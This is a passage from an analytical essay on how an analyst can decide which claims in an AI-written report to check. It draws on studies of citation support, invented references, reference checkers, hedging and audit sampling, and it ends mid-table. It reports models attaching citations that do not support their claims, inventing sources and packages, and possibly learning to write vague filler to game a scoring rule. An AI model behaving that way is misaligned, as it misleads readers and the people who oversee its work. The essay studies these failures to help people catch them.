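Empty claims also pad a report, and Bańka and Chudziak calculated that padding helps a report pass a partial check. If 200 of the market report's 1,000 claims are variations on "The sector faces both challenges and opportunities", the analyst can leave them out of the count or give more weight to specific claims.

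Huang and colleagues score their system by giving a supported claim 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in a vaguer form. A deleted claim earns nothing, and an unsupported one loses a point. If the vaguer version is certain to have support, keeping the original gives a higher expected score only when its own chance of support is above 80% (at 80%, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). Every vaguer version earns the same 0.6, so "at some point in history" would earn as much as "in the 1980s", and a model trained on this score could learn to write empty claims. Goren and colleagues' measure would give "at some point in history" a score close to zero.

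### Checkable details in human lies

Psychologists have studied whether people avoid inventing details that someone could check. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, tested this with written statements from 38 people. Their *verifiability approach* to lie detection predicts that liars will favor details that nobody can check. Liars want to give plenty of detail because detailed accounts sound honest, but they risk being caught if an investigator checks those details.

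*Verbal Lie Detection* (Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, 2022) includes among checkable details things a person did with someone they can name, and anything that a camera recorded or that left a trace, such as a receipt. "I bought a coffee by card at the station" is checkable, but "I sat alone in the park and watched a rabbit" probably isn't.

Nahari and colleagues, in *The verifiability approach* (2014), found that telling people about the method beforehand made lies easier to detect. They collected statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who hadn't, after warning half the participants that someone would examine whether their statements were verifiable. The warning led truth tellers to give more checkable details, but not liars. Among those warned, truth tellers gave about 18 checkable details on average and liars gave 7.

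An independent replication, *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021), found a much smaller difference between truth tellers and liars. In the study, 34 participants stole an exam and 38 went about their normal business on campus. Truth tellers gave about 7 checkable details on average and liars about 4. If the scores follow bell curves, that is an AUROC of about 0.64, compared with 0.79 in the original study. Counting all details, checkable or not, raised it to about 0.71. Fewer than half of the participants thought it likely that anyone would check what they wrote. All participants received the warning, so the study couldn't test whether the warning helps.

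Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that truth tellers give somewhat more checkable details than liars. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 comparisons and found a difference of 0.49 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), or an AUROC of about 0.64. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, combined 20 comparisons and found a difference of 0.42. Neither found that liars give more uncheckable details, which was the other half of the original prediction.

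It is less clear how well the approach works when liars try to beat it. Vrij and colleagues report a difference of 0.80 when interviewers ask for checkable details, which suggests that openness helps, but they note that most research on the approach comes from a few laboratories. In the meta-analysis of 28 comparisons, the effect was smaller when participants had an incentive to seem credible, as people with something to hide usually do.

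I would expect the approach to work less well on language models, because it seems to depend on people's reluctance to be caught.

Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which liars had to lie only about why they had carried out a mission. The interviewer asked only what they had done, so they could answer truthfully, but they still gave fewer details than truth tellers. They were evidently holding back, since they had nothing to invent. A language model has no obvious counterpart to this reluctance unless its training penalizes invented details, so it may be as likely to invent a checkable detail as an uncheckable one.

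### Specific claims are cheaper to refute

Exact claims are also worth checking because they are often quick to refute. The analyst can test "The market grew 4.2%" with one look at the official statistics. To test "The market performed strongly", she must decide what "strongly" means and then find suitable comparisons. If an exact claim takes 10 minutes to check and a vague one takes 40, she will find more errors per hour among the exact claims unless the vague ones are at least four times as likely to be wrong.

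She also learns more from confirming an exact claim than a vague one. In the example of the two writers, half of the vague guesses were right, so confirming a vague claim is only weak evidence that the writer knew the subject. An exact guess would rarely match the official figure, so confirming "4.2%" suggests the writer had a source. If the figure is wrong, she has reason to check the other figures in the passage more carefully.

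Quick checks catch many invented details in computer code, but not all. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests how models handle coding requests based on false premises, such as a request to use a software package that doesn't exist. Two-thirds of the invented answers were stated with complete confidence, so a reader could not have spotted them by looking for hedges. Nearly half would fail as soon as someone tried to install, import or compile the code. But another 43% would compile and run, so a reader would have to notice the false claim itself.

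A package that installs successfully may still be malicious, because attackers can register packages under names that models tend to invent. Finding that a package exists also doesn't show that it does what the model claims, just as finding a cited document doesn't show that it supports the claim.

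## Citations as a sign of support

A human writer who names a source has usually read it, but an AI system may not have, so a footnote in an AI-written report is a weaker reason for the analyst to skip checking a claim. If the market report attaches a footnote to "The market grew 4.2% in 2025", the footnote could refer to a document that never existed, or to a real document that gives a different figure. Software can often catch invented documents, but in recent tests of AI research tools, they were much less common than real documents that didn't support the claim.

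### Four things a citation can get right

A citation has to pass four tests before it supports a claim. From the cheapest to check to the most expensive, they are:

- *Existence.* The source is real. Software can search for its title or address in a database.
- *Access.* A reader can open it. Software can request the page and see whether it loads.
- *Relevance.* It deals with the same subject as the claim. Someone has to read at least the title or summary.
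- *Support.* It backs up the claim. Someone has to find the right passage and compare it with the claim.

A citation can link to a real, relevant source that doesn't support the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that the Taylor series, a tool for approximating functions, is a finite sum of terms. The claim cites an online calculus textbook. The link works and the book covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

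*How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) lists several ways a real source can fail to support a claim. In the market report, for example, the source might give 2.4% instead of 4.2%, or show that the market shrank. It might report growth in Germany when the claim is about Europe. It might confirm the growth but not the cause the report gives, or it might not address the claim at all.

A dead link doesn't prove that a page never existed, because someone may have removed it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy. Across ten AI systems, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were invented by this definition.

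The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a model made up the link. But the share of dead links with archived copies can suggest how a system produces its links. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had archived copies, so the agent had probably found real pages. None of the dead links from four other OpenAI models had archived copies.

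### Working links without support

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on whether cited sources support the claims. They gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions, and asked for reports with citations. A program then split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its sources. When a passage ended with a citation, the program also applied it to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage.

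The program downloaded each cited page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed the support test if the page contradicted it, left out the facts or left the judge uncertain. These are the results for seven of the 11 leading commercial models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
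|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but support ranged from 39% to 77%. Checking that a link works and leads to a relevant page is therefore a poor way to tell whether the page supports the sentence citing it. An analyst who applied only these checks to 100 of GPT-5.4's citations would accept about 94, and only about half of those would support their sentences. These checks also don't rank the models correctly on support. GPT-5.4 came first on links and second on relevance, but ninth on support.

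More searching made support worse. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two of the models could use their tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 uses. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who checked only those would have missed the decline in support.

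Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to combine accurately. The researchers' method of pairing sentences with citations may also have contributed. If longer reports put more sentences before each citation, the program would match each source to more claims, including some that the model did not cite it for.

The judge was an AI model, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions. Leung and colleagues, from the same company, later tested eight AI judges on 624 pairs of claims and sources with human-reviewed labels. On support, the judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75, where 1 means accepting every supporting source and no others. The differences between them could be due to chance, although the most expensive judge cost about 49 times as much as the cheapest. The test was deliberately hard, with many planted errors, but the support figures in *Cited but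 Not Verified* could still be off by a good deal. However, only a very biased judge would produce the whole gap between GPT-5.4's 94% for relevance and 48% for support.

### Unsupported claims may still be true

A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 85% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that coordinates the others and assembles the report. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were statements with no basis in what it had read. In the rest, the agent had read something that supported the statement but cited it incompletely, cited nothing or relied on notes that had no citation.

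Many mistakes seem to occur when an agent combines sources. Agents that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences or excerpts that Hirsch and colleagues sampled. An AI-Q agent that summarized all the documents from a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. Here too, an AI judge identified the mistakes, and it agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. If the pattern holds more widely, it makes sense to check a sentence that combines findings from several sources before one that summarizes a single page.

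Other recent tests also find that citations to real sources that don't support the claim are more common than citations to invented ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 legal citations from 15 models. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real law that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a law that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% right, compared with 48% in *Cited but Not Verified*, so a model's score on one kind of work may be a poor guide to its score on another.

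In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 3,342 citations by DeepSeek-V4 to real papers. An AI judge estimated that 41% fully supported the claim, 46% supported part of it and 13% didn't support it. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed any support that appeared only in the body of a paper.

Models that cite from memory still produce many doubtful references. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, without letting it search. They matched 78.3% of the references to real publications when the model used little reasoning and 84.8% when it used more. Some of the others may exist in places the researchers didn't search. At either setting, more cautious-sounding summaries of the model's reasoning did not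 consistently come with more verifiable references. The study didn't test whether the references supported particular claims, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is better than older models at choosing sources that do.

### Invented references in 111 million citations

Those tests examine what models produce, while Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for invented references that authors had left in their papers. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical research, and three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where researchers post work before peer review.

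They first searched two large databases for each reference's title, allowing for small differences in spelling, and matched 95.1%. An AI model then removed references to news articles and other non-academic material, and re-extracted some titles that software had garbled. That left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar, where a reference passed if the search found the paper itself or at least three records that mentioned the title.

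Some real references fail all of these steps, for example because they come from a small foreign-language journal that no database includes. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and attributed the increase to AI, rather than labeling individual references as invented. By August 2025 the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Students also searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and their results were broadly consistent with these estimates.

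Multiplying each month's increase by the number of references gives a monthly count of invented references, which was about 12,700 for August 2025. Zhao and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the monthly counts to project the rest of the year, and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. A projection can't be precise to six digits, and the true number may well be higher because the matching rules were lenient.

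Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references among many real ones. Rates are higher in the social sciences and computer science, in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance, and among small teams and authors with few earlier publications. When an invented reference names a real researcher, it tends to be a prominent one, so a familiar name is not a reason to skip checking a reference. The audit estimates that 79% of nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators, and that 85% of those in a set of bioRxiv preprints were still there when journals published the papers.

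Another audit found far fewer fabricated references. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), a team led by Maxim Topaz found a nonexistent reference in one of every 458 biomedical papers from 2025, and in one of every 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Retraction Watch also reports that 4,406 of the 97.1 million references the team verified were fabricated, or about one in 22,000. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 works out to one in 370. The audits cover different periods, and they probably also use different standards for calling a reference fabricated.

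Both audits count only references to works that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues think that real references that don't support the claim are more common, and that nobody can yet detect them reliably.

### Why automatic checkers raise so many false alarms

Because invented references are rare in published papers, a program that looks for them can be right about most references and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested this in *HALLMARK* with 2,526 references, of which 1,036 were correct and the rest had invented or altered details, such as a fake title or the wrong authors. They measured each checker's *detection rate*, the share of bad references it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, the share of correct references it flags.

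Claude Opus 4.7, working without any lookups, had a detection rate of 90.6% and a false-positive rate of 15.4%. Suppose it checks 1,000 references, of which 2% are bad, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic for papers submitted to a conference. It flags about 18 of the 20 bad references. It also flags 15.4% of the 980 correct ones, which makes 151. Only 18 of its 169 flags are right, or 11%. In general,

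share of flags that are right = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate of bad references, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Here are the results for four checkers at a base rate of 2%:

| Checker | Bad references flagged (of 20) | Correct references flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 | 11% |
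| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest share of correct flags because it rarely flags anything, but it misses half of the bad references. Claude Opus 4.7 would be much more useful for checking references that a model has produced from memory than for checking those in PubMed Central. If 20% of the references produced from memory were bad, about 60% of its flags would be right. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are bad, and at that rate fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

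When GPT-5.1 looked references up in databases, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. No database covers everything, so the model rejected many real papers. Without lookups, its false-positive rate rose from 41% on the main test to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which it had probably never seen in training.

Reference-checking software sometimes garbles a reference before looking it up. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined an earlier estimate of invented references in AI survey papers and found that all the apparent evidence came from such errors. The software had joined identifiers to the text after them, dropped spaces from titles and mistaken pieces of tables for references.

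A high detection rate can be misleading by itself. In *GhostCite* (2026), the most accurate of 13 models caught all 50 invalid references in a test, but it also rejected 88% of the valid ones.

Kim and colleagues got better results by having their own database tool check every reference and sending only the uncertain ones to an AI model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second checker, this method caught 99% of bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of good ones. If 2% of references were bad, about 35% of its flags would be correct. The researchers developed the tool alongside the test and regard this result as an upper limit. The other figures are also approximate, because most of the bad references were artificial and rewording the instructions changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

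A citation checker's false alarms matter less to the analyst than to a conference. A conference that trusts a false alarm may accuse a researcher of making up a source, but the analyst loses only the minute or two it takes to look for the reference herself. She can reasonably run a checker over every footnote in the market report, as long as she doesn't assume that an unflagged footnote supports its claim.

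### What a citation can tell the analyst

A citation is weak evidence that a claim is true. None of these studies measures whether cited claims are correct more often than uncited ones, so their results can't be used to calculate an AUROC for citations. Some evidence also suggests that models attach citations for superficial reasons. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examined the internal workings of a small Llama model as it answered questions from a document. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same names appeared in the question and the document. Larger models may work differently.

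A large number of citations isn't a reliable sign of support either. Onweller and colleagues found that the companies whose models cited most tended to have lower rates of support. In Rao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question and 8.5% were dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 and 4.2% were dead. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28 and had the highest share of dead links, at 9.4%. These comparisons are between whole models, so they don't show that a sentence with three footnotes is riskier than a sentence with one.

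Correct formatting is almost no evidence that a source supports a claim. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) makes the same point, drawing on earlier research which found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A dead link with no archived copy is a useful warning, but models can easily remove such links. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of dead ones fell below 1%. The tool tests only whether a page loads, so the replacement pages may not support the claims any better.

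The format of a citation affects how long a claim takes to check. Readers can go straight to the evidence if the citation links to a specific page and quotes the relevant passage, but they have to search for it if the citation only names a 300-page report.

A citation is useful to the analyst mainly because it can save her time. Suppose she needs 5 minutes to open a cited page and find the relevant passage, and 30 minutes to check a claim from scratch. If the page supports the claim, she is done in 5 minutes. If it doesn't, she still doesn't know whether the claim is true and needs another 30. When a share *s* of citations support their claims, a check takes 5 + 30 × (1 − *s*) minutes on average, or about 12 minutes at Claude Opus 4.5's rate of support and 21 at GPT-5.4's. Following the citation first saves time as long as *s* is above 5/30, or about 17%, which is roughly GPT-5.4's rate when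 it could use its tools 150 times.

A reader who only has to establish whether a report's sources support its claims can stop after 5 minutes, whether or not they do. To establish whether the claims are true, she also needs to consider whether the sources are any good, because a bad source can support a false claim. For example, a search engine advised adding glue to pizza sauce, and its source, a joke on a forum, fully supported that advice.

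## Ranking claims by the expected value of checking them

Suppose the analyst knows that a hedged claim is more likely to be wrong than a flat one. She still can't tell which to check first, because the board's decision may depend on the flat claim, and the hedged one may take her all afternoon. If her aim is to prevent as much harm as possible, she needs to weigh four things:

value of a check = (chance that the claim is wrong × harm if the error stands × chance that the check finds it) ÷ cost of the check

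She can estimate the first factor from surface features. In her report, 30% of hedged claims and 5% of flat ones are wrong. The harm is what the company would lose if nobody corrected the error, and it is zero if the board would act the same way whether the market grew 4.2% or 2.4%. The third factor accounts for the chance that a check misses an error. Official statistics will settle a growth figure, but a few interviews may not reveal that a claim about customers' tastes is wrong. The main resource a check uses is her time.

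Here is the rule applied to four claims, with invented figures:

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Harm if it stands | Chance the check finds the error | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The market probably grew 4.2%" | 30% | $10,000 | 95% | 10 | $285 |
| "The license allows resale in Canada" | 5% | $200,000 | 80% | 30 | $267 |
| "The largest supplier is German" | 5% | $10,000 | 95% | 5 | $95 |
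| "Customers appear to prefer the older model" | 30% | $20,000 | 40% | 60 | $40 |

The two hedged claims come first and last. The analyst would start at the top and work down until her time ran out. In this example, the chance of error varies sixfold and the harm twentyfold, so even a rough guess at the harm is worth making. The rule doesn't account for what checking one claim reveals about neighboring claims, or for the damage done by wrongly rejecting a true claim.

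### When unhedged claims should come first

At the error rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers are worth checking first if every error does the same harm and every check takes the same effort. Unhedged answers are worth checking first if their errors do more than about 1.6 times as much harm as errors in hedged answers (64.0% ÷ 40.2%). Given the number of answers in the study, a rough calculation puts this threshold between 1.4 and 1.8.

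When an analyst ranks claims by several features together, it takes a larger difference in harm to change the order. Sadi and colleagues found that models got 67.2% of specialist questions wrong when a key detail was missing, compared with 28.9% of complete questions on general subjects. An error on a complete general question would therefore have to do about 2.3 times as much harm as one on an incomplete specialist question for the general claim to be checked first. But one claim in a business report can easily matter ten times as much as another, so the analyst should probably begin by marking the claims the decision depends on.

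### How far readers rely on hedged and cited claims

An error does harm only if somebody acts on it, so the harm depends partly on how readers respond to its wording. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* with bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

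Participants relied on English answers 66% of the time when the wording expressed strong certainty. They relied less on hedged answers and more on plain ones, such as "The answer is...". A wrong claim can therefore mislead people even when it is stated plainly.

Rathi and colleagues define overreliance risk as the reliance rate multiplied by the error rate. GPT-4o was wrong in 11.3% of its strongly worded English answers, and the reliance rate was 66.3%, so the risk was 7.5%. In Japanese, the risk was 11.7%. Participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese, where hedges are more common. If hedges lose their force when they are common, a report that hedges every sentence may do little to prevent overreliance. The error rates come from 2024 models, but people's reactions to wording have probably changed less than the models have.

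Two other studies disagree about how much difference a hedge makes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hedged all of an AI's wrong turns and none of its correct ones. People accepted 34% of the wrong turns with hedges, compared with 59% without. Their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. Hedges placed according to the AI's own uncertainty were less accurate, with 29 out of 42 falling on wrong turns.

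People seem to take much less notice of expressions of uncertainty in ordinary conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. Relative to acceptance, expressions of uncertainty raised the odds of a request for support by only 10% and the odds of a dispute by 4%. Together, these effects would lower acceptance by one or two percentage points. Some users may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it, and people may pay less attention to hedges in a chat than in an experiment about judging answers.

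The order of checking depends on which of these results the analyst believes. The table multiplies the error rates from *Wrong with Confidence* by three possible rates of acceptance:

| How readers respond | Errors they accept per 100 hedged claims | Errors they accept per 100 unhedged claims |
|---|---|---|
| They accept everything | 64 | 40 |
| They accept about 70% of hedged claims and 71% of others, as in the conversations | 45 | 29 |
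| They accept 34% of hedged errors and 59% of others, as in the experiment | 22 | 24 |

If readers ignore hedges, she should check hedged claims first. If they respond to hedges as strongly as readers did in the experiment, hedged and unhedged claims are almost equally worth checking. The calculation mixes studies of different tasks, so it can't establish which claims to check first for any particular board. It also assumes the board will see the hedges, but someone copying the claims onto a slide may leave the hedges out.

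A hedge may also encourage readers to open a source. Sohn, Hong and Park found in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that adding "I'm not sure" to answers raised the rate of source-checking from 30% to 70%. But only six people took part, and the figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that people who left an irrelevant source unopened adopted nearly every answer, while those who left a relevant one unopened adopted about 62%.

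Citations make readers more trusting, which is the opposite of what hedges do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were links that a web search had found for the answer, and others were random links from other people's questions.

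People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, and they trusted answers with relevant links most. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked citations in about 10% of cited answers (193 of 1,976), and hovering over a citation to see its address counted as a check. When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

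Chatbots can also sound well sourced without giving any source. Biswas and Lin found phrases that appealed to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. Their software overcounted such phrases, so the first figure may be nearer 21%.

These results favor checking cited claims on which a decision depends. Readers will probably trust them and not look at the source.

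Trying to save checks by showing the board which claims are uncertain can backfire. In the large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often. Showing it for the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less.

### Accepting or deleting some claims without a check

The analyst can also delete a doubtful claim without checking it. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study a two-stage procedure that includes this option:

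1. A cheap signal gives each claim a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be right.
2. The analyst accepts claims that score above an upper threshold.
3. She deletes claims that score below a lower threshold.
4. She gives the remaining claims a costly check and keeps those that pass.

To set the thresholds, she can measure every loss in checks. Suppose accepting a wrong claim is as bad as having to do 20 checks, and deleting a right one is as bad as having to do 4. If a claim has a probability *w* of being right, the expected loss is 1 for checking it, 20 × (1 − *w*) for accepting it, and 4 × *w* for deleting it. She picks the option with the smallest expected loss, so she accepts claims that are more than 95% likely to be right, deletes those that are less than 25% likely, and checks everything in between. If either mistake were less bad than having to do a single check, she would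 never check anything.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that two thresholds of this kind are the best policy when the score is well calibrated. The score also has to be *sharp*, meaning that it is often close to 0 or 1. If 90% of claims are right, a score of 0.9 for every claim is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish one claim from another.

An analyst can use hedges to decide which answers to check first, but not which to skip. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 36% of hedged answers and about 60% of unhedged ones were right. Both figures lie between 25% and 95%, so every answer would go to the costly check.

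In practice, nobody knows in advance how well a signal is calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed a method that adjusts the thresholds as checks come in. The user sets one limit on the share of wrong claims the system accepts and another on the share of right claims it rejects. When a check finds that a claim is wrong, the upper threshold rises if the claim scored above it and falls slightly if the claim scored below it. The lower threshold responds similarly to right claims.

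The method also checks a few high-scoring and low-scoring claims at random. Without these checks, errors in the claims it had accepted would never come to light.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay below the chosen limits plus a margin, whatever the claims are and however bad the quick signal is. But the margin shrinks slowly as the number of claims grows. If a report contains 100 wrong claims and the system randomly checks one in ten of the claims it would otherwise accept or reject without checking, the margin at 95% confidence is more than 100 percentage points, so the guarantee doesn't limit the error rate. Reducing the margin to five points would take more than 35,000 wrong claims. The method did much better than this worst case in tests, where error rates settled close to the chosen limit of 15%.

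Even a useful guarantee would apply only on average. The system could meet its limit while accepting very few errors about market size and many about licensing law. The limit also applies to the share of wrong claims that the system accepts, not the share of accepted claims that are wrong.

The two-stage method can require far fewer thorough checks when the quick signal clearly separates right from wrong. Kiyani and colleagues had a model solve small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. With a thorough check on every step, it solved 44.2% of puzzles and used 5.32 checks per puzzle. The two-stage method solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, 46% fewer. With the quick signal alone, the model solved 33.6%. The signal was less decisive on the hardest set of mathematics problems, where the two-stage method solved 60% with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

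### How much a weak signal can add

When the analyst can check only a small share of the claims, there is a limit to how much a cheap signal can help her find errors. You proved a general version of it in *Epistemic Throughput*. The result concerns finding records that are worth verifying, but the same mathematics applies to finding wrong claims:

share of checked claims that are wrong ≤ *p* + √(0.35 × *J* ÷ *a*)

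Here *p* is the base rate, *a* is the share of claims she checks, and *J* is how much the signal reveals about whether a claim is wrong, measured in bits. In *Wrong with Confidence*, *J* is about 0.023 bits for hedges, roughly 2% of what she would need to identify every wrong answer. If she checks 100 of 1,000 answers, she can find at most 73 errors by this formula, compared with 64 if she checks hedged answers and 44 if she chooses at random. Checking hedged answers therefore works fairly well for such a weak signal, and no other way of using hedges could find many more errors.

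Because of the square root, a signal that reveals a quarter as much can still provide up to half the boost over random checking. The formula also allows a larger boost when fewer answers can be checked, but the actual boost may fall short of that limit. If the analyst can check only 10 answers, the formula allows all 10 to be errors, but she should expect to find only 6 or 7 because she can't tell which of the hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

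Someone who can check very few claims needs a signal that makes a few of them stand out as extremely suspicious. You shows that, for weak signals whose scores follow a bell curve, screening 1,000 claims per check instead of 10 nearly doubles the boost from screening. If a few scores are far more extreme than a bell curve would produce, the boost can more than triple. These results assume that nobody adjusts the claims to get past the screen.

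### Signals that are not in the text

If the analyst has access to the model that wrote the report, she may be able to use its word probabilities, or the agreement between its repeated answers, as quick signals of how reliable a claim is. She can also ask a second model whether a claim is right.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three signals of whether GPT-4.1 mini's answers to 50 very hard science questions were right. Agreement between repeated answers had a correlation of 0.31 with being right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.21 for confidence ratings that the model gave when asked, and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to "true" when judging its own answer.

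The methods ranked differently depending on the measure. When the researchers counted the errors that remained after keeping only the most trusted answers, the confidence ratings did better than agreement. With only 50 questions, all of these differences could be due to chance. The model gave a usable confidence rating for only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems, and its average rating was 92% even though it got almost everything wrong.

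Word probabilities were the best calibrated signal on multiple-choice questions, but they are less useful for a written report. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and had some of the models write out their answers, hedges and word probabilities were both poorly calibrated. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 49 percentage points for hedges and 54 for word probabilities. In free writing, word probabilities partly measure how predictable the phrasing is, and a false sentence can be very predictable.

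Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. Even the service that Sadi and colleagues used for open models didn't return them, and the team didn't run its planned test of repeated answers. Their study therefore can't show whether either signal would have worked better than hedges on the same questions.

A second model's verdict looks more promising, particularly if the model is asked about a specific fault. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems. gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged whether one proposed error was real and serious. The tasks differ, so most of the gain may come from the second being easier.

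Nie and colleagues built a screening system on this difference. One step splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for possible errors in each. Another step checks every proposed error, and the system rejects the solution if this check confirms a serious one. They compared the system with asking the model for a verdict many times and counting the votes. On the research-level problems, with at most 5% of valid solutions wrongly rejected, voting screened out 36% of the invalid solutions and the new system screened out 58%. Across all their tests, the new system reduced the number of invalid solutions left for people to review by an average of 46%.

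They also give a formula for the work that remains:

reviews per valid solution found = 1 + (1 − *v*)(1 − *t*) / (*v*(1 − *f*))

where *v* is the share of solutions that are valid, *t* the share of invalid ones screened out, and *f* the share of valid ones wrongly rejected. If 5% of solutions are valid and the screen wrongly rejects 5% of those, raising *t* from 36% to 58% cuts the work from about 14 reviews per valid solution to about 9. To get this result on new problems, someone would first have to set the rejection threshold, for example by checking a small sample.

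For the market report, the analyst could ask a second model to name specific faults, such as "the cited page gives 2.4%, not 4.2%", instead of asking whether the report is accurate. She can often settle an objection like that in a few minutes. None of these studies tested the method on business reports. The second model's objections also won't show which errors would change the board's decision, so she would still have to estimate the harm herself.

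## Random and weighted audit samples

If the analyst checks the 100 claims that look most worth checking and corrects 35 of them, the board may ask how many errors are left in the other 900. She can't answer from these results because her checks were *targeted*, meaning that she chose the claims for their features. To learn about the claims she hasn't examined, she needs *random* checks, in which she draws claims by lot with known probabilities.

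### What a sample without errors proves

An analyst who checks 59 claims chosen at random and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the report's claims are wrong. If exactly 5% were wrong, each claim she drew would have a 95% chance of being right, so the chance that all 59 were right would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A higher error rate would make that chance even smaller.

For any limit *r* on the error rate, the number of checks *n* has to satisfy

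(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which works out to roughly 3 ÷ *r* checks. If she wants to allow for one error in the sample, she needs about half as many again:

| Limit on the error rate | Random checks needed if none finds an error | Random checks needed if one finds an error |
|---|---|---|
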